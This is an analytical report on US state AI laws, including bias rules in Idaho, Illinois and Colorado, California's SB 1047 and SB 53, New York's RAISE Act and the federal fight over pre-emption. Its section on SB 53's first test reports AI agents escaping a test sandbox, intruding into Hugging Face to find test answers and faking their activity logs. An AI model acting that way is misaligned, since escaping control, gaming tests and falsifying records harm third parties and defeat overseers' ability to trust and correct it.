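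In February 2019 two Idaho legislators, Republican state representative Greg Chaney and Democratic state senator Cherie Buckner-Webb, proposed to ban any criminal risk-assessment tool unless it was shown to be free of bias. In KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*, Chaney said the support from both parties did not surprise him because "nobody wants to see racial bias baked into our system". Their bill, House Bill 118, also required builders to open their data to the public and barred them from using trade secrets to keep it from defendants.

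Idaho's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) defined a pretrial risk assessment tool as "free of bias" if it predicted equally successfully for people in protected classes, such as racial minorities, and for everyone else, and if its error rate was balanced between them. These conditions can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B would miss court or commit a crime if released. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of these people as high risk and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so its errors are balanced. It flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 32 in group B, 16 of them correctly. A "high risk" label is therefore correct 80% of the time in group A but 50% of the time in group B, so the tool is biased if "equally successfully" means that its labels must be equally reliable.

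At the committee hearing, one representative denied that the bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". He argued that the existing bail system, which keeps people in jail because they are poor, was the real source of unfairness and that the bill would delay its reform. Supporters argued for transparency instead. Jeff Clayton, director of the American Bail Coalition, told the committee to open the tools to inspection even if it could not agree on how to deal with racial bias.

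A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described an earlier lawsuit over an algorithm that the state had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because it turned a dispute about bail into one about how government uses software. Jacobson and colleagues treat the testimony as an important step towards unanimity and an example of subsystem shopping.

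The House removed the bias requirement and passed the bill by 66 votes to 2. The Senate amended it further and approved it by 33 to 0, and the House then passed the final version by 60 to 0, according to LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019). The governor signed it on 28 March.

It is less clear that party loyalty threatened the original bill. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019) shows that one Democrat and one Republican cast the two early votes against it, and the version with the bias rule never reached a vote of the full House. Chaney gave a more practical explanation. In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019), he writes that the strongest resistance came when users of the tools all but admitted that the tools could not pass the test, so the bill would have abolished them. He also told MuckRock, in *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*,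 that the committee had become "bogged down" in how to test for bias. A legislator of either party could have raised these objections to such a demanding policy tool.

The bail industry had its own reasons to help. Its companies earn money when defendants pay them to guarantee bail, so they lose customers when a score persuades judges to release people without payment. Jacobson and colleagues report that Clayton was central to drafting and amending the bill, and use the case to argue that an industry threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation. John Arnold, whose organisation had developed one of the most widely used tools, was expected to oppose the bill but endorsed the demand for transparency.

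### Illinois: notice first, race data later

Jaime Andrade, a Democratic state representative in Illinois, learned in a graduate class that employers were using AI to analyse the facial expressions of job applicants in video interviews. His bill, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, required employers to tell applicants about the AI, explain how it worked and obtain their consent. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, called it a good "personal protection bill" in the House debate.

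The sharpest criticism came from Andrade's own party. TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* reports that Democrat Mary Flowers asked how anyone could know the software did not discriminate, and argued that a notice requirement would protect employers who used it. "You're giving them a way out," she said. Andrade answered that employers were already using it.

The Illinois House passed HB 2557 by 101 votes to 3 in March 2019. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce then asked for changes, and the Senate amended the bill so that employers had to delete videos only if the applicant asked. It also dropped the requirement that notice and consent be in writing. The amended bill passed the Senate 58 to 0 and the House 115 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019).

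In 2021 Andrade returned to the question Flowers had raised. House Bill 53 covered employers that relied solely on AI to decide who got an in-person interview. They would have to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who were and were not chosen, and a state department would examine the data for bias. The bill set no penalties. A Republican supporter, Representative Wheeler, described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but other Republicans thought that even reporting was too much to ask of small businesses.

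HB 53 passed the Illinois House by 112 votes to 5 and the Senate by 43 to 11 (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of HB 53*, 2021). Jacobson and colleagues describe this as an emerging partisan divide, with a small bloc of Republicans opposed in each chamber. This fits the Senate, where the vote two years earlier had been unanimous. But in the House, only two more members voted no than on the first vote in 2019, and most Republicans supported the bill.

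### Colorado: two bills, a year apart

In 2021 Colorado Democrats introduced a bill to stop insurers from discriminating unfairly, including through algorithms and outside data about their customers. In *Restrict Insurers' Use of External Consumer Data* (2021), policy analyst Andrea Kuwik explained how such data can carry discrimination into insurance. She cited research showing that lenders reject black adults more than twice as often as white adults for several kinds of credit. People who are turned down borrow at higher interest, default more often and end up with worse credit scores. An insurer that sets prices by credit score would then charge them more, even without asking about race.

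At the hearings on Colorado's SB169, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial bias existed in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should correct it. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021), and the bill passed on party lines, 41 to 23 in the House and 19 to 13 in the Senate.

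A year later, Colorado legislators considered a bill on facial recognition by government. The Denver Gazette's *State Senate approves restricting facial recognition technology in Colorado* (2022) reports that the Senate's first version limited government and police use of the technology and banned it in public and charter schools until 2025. Some of the Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. Race was one of several concerns raised.

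This time six academics testified or sent statements, all in favour. The only two opposing witnesses represented a trade association and Clearview AI, which sells facial-recognition software. The technology's users were split. A representative of Colorado's police chiefs wanted to pause new purchases until there were rules, while the director of a body that shares information among law enforcement agencies thought the tools could improve public safety if used lawfully.

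The final votes were 53 to 12 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Republican senators voted 8 to 7 in favour. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows them split 7 to 7 because it lists Kevin Priola as a Democrat, though he did not leave the Republican Party until that August. Priola had opposed the insurance bill in committee in 2021 but co-sponsored the facial-recognition bill.

Jacobson and colleagues credit the academics, the divided users and the decision to combine schools with policing, which kept the bill from becoming purely a crime bill. All three probably helped, but the two bills also differed in whom they restricted. A conservative who dislikes rules for insurance companies may welcome limits on government surveillance. Two bills are too few to measure how much each difference contributed.

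### Who had to pay

The five laws can also be compared by who had to change what they did.

| Law | Whom it restricted | Treatment of bias | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk assessment | Courts, counties and the makers of the tools | Removed before the first floor vote | Unanimous on the final version |
| Illinois 2019, video interviews | Employers, lightly | Not covered | Unanimous on the final version |
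| Illinois 2021, race reporting | Employers relying solely on AI | Reporting, without penalties | Most in the House, fewer in the Senate |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Insurers | The purpose of the law | None |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Police, schools and other public bodies | One concern among several | About half in the Senate |

Republican support was weakest where a law placed a real burden on an established private industry and strongest where it restricted government or asked little of business. Heninger's critic similarly argued that the parties split over climate change when policies began to cost a powerful industry money. The insurance bill combined racial framing with costs to industry, so it is unclear from these cases which of them reduced Republican support. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson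 and colleagues, 2024) also found partisan divides over AI laws on consumer protection, which usually have both features.

If cost is the better explanation, careful wording will help a bill's sponsor less than the four triggers suggest. Developers had little at stake in most of these laws, and those who objected had no experienced lobby. That changed with later state laws on frontier AI, beginning with California's, which apply to the developers themselves.

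### Pseudo-consensus

Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild rules may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties supported the same rules for different reasons. Republicans may have voted for notice and consent rules because these implied that the state approved of the technology, or because they hoped to avoid stricter ones. Democrats may have voted for the same rules because they could get nothing stronger, or because they expected to add more later.

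That would still be a middle ground on policy, but outsiders may mistake the vote for a shared belief and expect the agreement to survive the next bill. The evidence about motives is thin, though. Andrade did seek further legislation in 2021, as the theory predicts a Democrat would, but the researchers mostly infer what Republicans wanted from the kinds of bills they accepted.

The forecast that bipartisanship would fade is open to question too. The cases do not show a steady decline, because Colorado's party-line vote came a year before its bipartisan one. Illinois passed a much stronger law against discriminatory AI in hiring in 2024, and its sponsors' announcement, *Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination*, describes "strong bipartisan support", though sponsors have an interest in saying so. In February, NPR Illinois (2026) found Democrats and Republicans in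 most states working together to regulate AI and the data centres that run it. The political scientist David Primo told it that large technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments". Resentment of those companies may keep the parties cooperating for longer than vagueness about AI did.

### The price of leaving bias out

Idaho's final law gives defendants the right to check how a tool calculated their score and opens the tool's data to the public, but it does not require anyone to test for bias. The ACLU of Idaho had asked for annual validation and proof that the tools did not preserve existing bias (*HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm*, 2019). KTVB's *Predicting risk* reports that Ada County assessed people about 5,700 times between February and late 2019 and had moved to a revised version of its tool by November.

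Transparency could still expose bias if someone studied the tools. Michael Ekstrand, a professor at Boise State University, told the committee that he would like to do so if he could get the data. Chaney said in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* that he hoped watchdogs would find any biases and "push the issues". A legislature that drops a testing requirement and relies on volunteers needs to pay for the research or set a date to review the results, and Idaho's law does neither.

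Illinois did not add a reporting duty until 2021, two years after its 2019 law, and the duty is narrow. It applies only to employers that rely solely on AI, so a company can avoid it by having a recruiter review the software's choices. Consent is also weak protection for people who need the job. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a Cornell professor who supported the 2019 law, told TechTarget that the imbalance of power between applicant and employer makes such consent less meaningful.

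Some camps give up more than others by keeping race out of the debate. AI safety advocates can usually describe their concerns without mentioning race, but for AI ethics advocates discrimination is often the reason for having a law. Flowers voted against a bill that nearly all her colleagues considered progress, because it left out discrimination.

Sponsors do not always have to give up rules on discrimination to pass a bill. Colorado's Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in 2021, so they kept discrimination at the centre of the insurance law and passed it without Republican votes. In Idaho, where Democrats held 14 of 70 House seats, even a Republican sponsor could not keep the bias rule.

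## California's two frontier AI bills, 2024–2025

The first state laws on AI cost the companies that build it very little. In 2024 California legislators passed a bill that would have put binding safety duties on the developers of frontier AI. The bill divided Democrats, scientists and AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill by the same author, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, and some critics of the first bill welcomed the second. Both bills dealt with the same danger and differed mainly in the policy tool, so comparing them shows how far a milder tool can bring opponents together and what its supporters give up.

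### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered an AI model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and that computing cost more than $100 million. Companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model could also be covered developers. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; or something comparably grave.

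SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and build the ability to shut down the model and every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

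Under the liability provisions, only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. The state had to show a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, and a catastrophe alone would not have been enough. A court could compare the developer's precautions with those of its rivals. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones. The state could also claim damages.

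### An argument about the future

AI safety advocates led the support for SB 1047. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, among the bill's backers. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, said California should probably pass it.

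OpenAI, Google, Meta and many venture capitalists opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Meta, which let anyone download and modify its models, had a particular reason to object because the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over many modified copies too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would hurt academic and open-source research. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber).

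Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom about the bill, though federal politicians don't usually intervene in state legislation. They called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some industry figures dismissed those concerns as "science fiction". Wiener recalls that opponents called the bill's supporters "doomers" and "decels", meaning people who want to decelerate AI.

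The bill's terms encouraged debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. No AI model had caused mass casualties, so legislators deciding whether to require audits also had to decide whether such a disaster was plausible. People who thought it was not had little reason to examine whether $100 million was a sensible threshold. Accelerationists and many AI ethics advocates also tend to be on the same side of the catastrophe question, which left AI safety advocates with fewer natural allies.

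Wiener and his colleagues made the bill milder as it went through the legislature. *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the law firm Foley, describes an early version built around a "positive safety determination", a developer's reasonable belief that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to one. Later versions dropped that test. In August 2024 legislators also replaced a proposed state regulator with a nine-member board, removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements and limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm had occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" of safety.

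These changes shifted the position of one major company, Anthropic, which had said in July that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition after the amendments, and most of the bill's other prominent opponents stayed opposed. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

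### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted Wiener's main premise, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might need to act without Congress. He objected to the bill's focus on the largest models, because smaller, specialised ones could prove as dangerous and a law based on size might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI was developing.

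The first objection is partly right, since a small model trained only on biological data might help someone make a pathogen and still cost far less than $100 million. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the law Newsom signed a year later covered fewer developers. The second objection applies better to hiring software than to general-purpose models, because a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent has that ability whether a bank or a chemistry laboratory is using it.

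Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The veto message did combine the criticisms of accelerationists, who thought the bill would slow the industry, with those of AI ethics advocates, who had long wanted lawmakers to concentrate on present harms. Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Such a position can look moderate because it combines views from two camps, even when the camps disagree with each other.

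### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules. Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Including a prominent critic made it harder for the industry to dismiss the results.

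*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group completed in June, took "trust but verify" as its principle. It argued that developers know most about their own models, so the state should let them design their safety practices, make them disclose those practices, and give outsiders ways to check them. The report compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers hid what they knew about lung cancer, and argued that regulators could have acted sooner if the companies had had to publish their research.

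The report also recommended that developers report serious incidents, that users be able to report them voluntarily, and that legislators consider protecting employees who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law. It favoured independent evaluation of safety practices. It advised against using company size as the threshold for regulation, because small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.

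Under this approach, legislators no longer had to agree on how likely a catastrophe was before supporting a middle policy.

### SB 53

Wiener's new bill began in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July, after the expert report, he added the disclosure rules. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the final Senate vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as the vote on SB 1047. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so the vote probably split close to party lines. If so, Republicans withdrew their support once the bill placed duties on a private industry, as some did in Illinois and all did over Colorado's insurance law. The compromise did more to settle a dispute among Democrats and AI companies than to bring the two parties together.

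Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models against theft, use outside evaluators and handle the dangers of using their models internally. The state sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a company that breaks its own published rules can be fined. These developers must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

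| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers within scope | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train a model | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in some cases | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
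| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | The developer chooses the standard, publishes it and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; mostly for actual harm |
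| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, on a department's advice |

### The case for disclosure as a middle ground

The compromise was strong because a wide range of people accepted it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists more than 50 supporting organisations, including labour unions, children's advocates, privacy groups and research institutes that study extinction risks. AI safety advocates and groups closer to the AI ethics camp both supported the bill.

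Anthropic endorsed the bill without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and argued that without such a requirement, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety work. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that Meta called the bill a step towards the balance it wanted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had criticised SB 1047, called the new bill a "victory for reasonable voices".

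The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations softened their opposition but did not drop it. They thanked Wiener for improving the bill but said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. They argued that a $1 million fine was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also repeated Newsom's earlier complaint that the law would miss dangerous models that small developers might build.

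There is also an argument for starting with disclosure even if stricter rules will eventually be necessary. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. Disclosure should produce the evidence that later rules need. The conservative American Enterprise Institute generally favours light regulation, but its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

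Factors other than the choice of policy tool could explain this support, however. By 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue. Newsom had commissioned the report behind the bill, which made another veto less likely. A company might also prefer a mild state law now to a harsher one later.

### The case that it was a weak remainder

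SB 1047 would have stopped a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 leaves that decision with the company. The compromise worked partly by leaving out the hard question of 2024, which was whether the state should ever be able to overrule the company. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

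Disclosure had also been stronger in earlier drafts. The committee's analysis lists what legislators gave up to satisfy opponents:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered;
- a maximum fine of $10 million, ten times the final one;
- whistleblower protection for contractors, such as outside testers;
- incident reports on some events that had not yet caused harm.

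Without audits, the law did little to meet the "verify" half of the expert report's principle. The revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million, went against the report's advice about company size. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes left too few people eligible for protection. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report legal violations, and the expert report had warned that a dangerous decision may be legal.

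When a law holds companies to their own promises, they can benefit from promising less. Under SB 53 a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a finding by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. Anthropic had hoped the law would help prevent such retreats. It did not prevent them, but it does make those by the companies it covers easier to see.

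SB 53 has no equivalent of the rule that let members of the ozone treaty tighten its schedule by vote. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but the legislature must pass another bill to adopt them, and that bill would face the same lobbying.

### The first test

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a serious incident tested it that summer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked the break-in to its own testing. According to Mission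 Local, about 700 AI agents took part, and an investigation by the research non-profit METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. KQED reads the law as excluding OpenAI's test outright. That is debatable, because OpenAI was testing its models' skill at hacking, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. Snow's conclusion is defensible because the increase in catastrophic risk is a harder condition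 to meet.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The incident fits part of the bill's definition well, since the models acted on their own in ways no user had requested and the company's technical controls failed. But it also had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that too. The audits are a stronger argument for the older bill. OpenAI chose to let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to unredacted records. It is impossible to know whether an audit would have prevented the escape.

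Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. The emergency office says SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for a stolen password but less convincing for a group of models that escaped control, because disclosure laws exist to collect evidence of such near misses. A broader definition of an incident would have covered the escape without fines based on training costs or a ban on risky releases. The failure to cover it is therefore stronger evidence against the late amendments than against disclosure as a policy.

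It is hard to tell how well companies follow the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

Enforcement has come through the attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office opened a formal investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are and calls the attack "entirely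 foreseeable". The case was less than three weeks old in early December. Even a victory would not fix the reporting rule, since the state learned about the attack from the companies' own announcements.

The incident has changed positions more than the disclosures have. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53. Wiener told KQED in July that the law was strong, but by September he had joined calls to slow frontier development. Earlier in the year he had said audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Wiener was running for Congress and had reason to present SB 1047 as vindicated, but OpenAI had no such motive.

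### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, took a similar path but was not vetoed. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democrat whose later run for Congress an industry-funded super PAC opposed. Both houses passed the bill in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety plans and incident reports, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Like SB 1047, it barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

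While New York's bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the San Francisco Public Press contrasted the state's legislators, who had largely kept their stiff fines, with California's, who had weakened theirs. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fine to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, and removed the ban on risky releases. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office, which California does not have.

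Illinois has since enacted a law of the same type. Companies can comply more easily with similar rules in three states than with three different sets of rules, which weakens one common argument for pre-emption. But New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so for now nearly all the evidence about enforcing such rules comes from California.

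## The national fight over who regulates AI, 2025–2026

Congress has passed no laws aimed at frontier AI, so the only American ones come from the states. From the spring of 2025 the Trump administration, its allies in Congress and much of the industry tried to stop the states through pre-emption, the use of a national law or order to override state laws on the same subject. They argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down. Their opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to offer instead, so pre-emption would leave AI companies with hardly any rules. The two sides fought over a budget bill, an executive order and the congressional elections of November 2026, and their dispute is the best evidence so far on whether the parties are dividing over AI.

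### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI laws in May 2025. They put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that also cut back the clean-energy credits, and the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

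Senate Republicans were using the budget procedure that allows only measures on taxes and spending. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to certain federal broadband funds, which states could receive only if they stopped enforcing their AI laws.

The coalition against the moratorium was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it. So did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who objected to Washington taking power from the states. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist with a large populist audience, attacked it as a gift to technology companies. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and fake sexual images. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology changing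 so fast. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

The members of this coalition had different views of AI. Each wanted to protect a different state law, or the power to pass one, and they could all do so with the same vote. The coalition was a middle ground on policy, but a purely defensive one.

Blackburn first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Other opponents called the exemptions too narrow, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed deleting the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the moratorium. The Future of Privacy Forum's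 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this result with a narrower proposal a year later.

The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Republican leaders had kept the moratorium in the bill until the last night of voting. Once Blackburn left the deal, its supporters no longer had the votes, and senators gained nothing by defending an unpopular measure that was bound to fail. Even Cruz voted to delete his own provision. The Senate rejected the moratorium without agreeing on an alternative, much as it had unanimously rejected one kind of climate treaty in the Byrd–Hagel Resolution of 1997.

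### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders in the House tried that autumn to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state law, so Trump used his to put pressure on the states. He told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, according to ArentFox Schiff's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*, a law firm's summary. He also ordered a review to find state laws that, in the administration's view, impose ideological bias or change truthful AI outputs. Trump then returned to Cruz's method, this time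 without a vote in Congress. States that did not comply could lose federal money, including broadband funds, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

Trump also asked for a draft law that would pre-empt state rules. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, it would exempt rules on child safety, most rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, and rules on the states' own use of AI. These exemptions look like an attempt to win back part of the coalition that had defeated the moratorium, since child safety had been one of its main concerns and local opposition to data centres was growing.

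The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceiving consumers. In a proposed policy statement, it warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy laws in Colorado and other states might be deceiving their customers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. For example, a hiring model might score applicants from one racial group lower than others, and its developer might adjust the scores to comply with a state law against discriminatory results. On the FTC's theory, the adjusted scores could mislead the employer who pays for them, so obeying the state law could mean breaking federal law. The theory assumes that the original scores were accurate, which critics of such software usually dispute.

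Colorado passed its law in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state had already repealed it when the administration made it the centre of its case in July 2026 (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The repeal is weak evidence that federal pressure worked, because Colorado's legislators had postponed the law before Trump signed the order. The choice of target also matters because, by complaining about bias rather than cost or complexity, the administration tied state AI laws to the parties' long dispute over race, one of the partisan triggers that had divided Colorado's state legislators in 2021.

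States kept enacting AI laws after the order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later the same month. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom signed California laws that set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). These laws fill part of the gap left when legislators dropped audits from SB 53.

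Pre-emption returned to Congress in 2026 in a milder form. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. Unlike the moratorium, it offered the states' defenders a set of national rules in exchange. Two more members from each party joined them. According to a news story on ArcaMax, the three-year clause had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

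### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025, a few weeks after the moratorium failed. It favours light regulation and a single national rulebook. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network began with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

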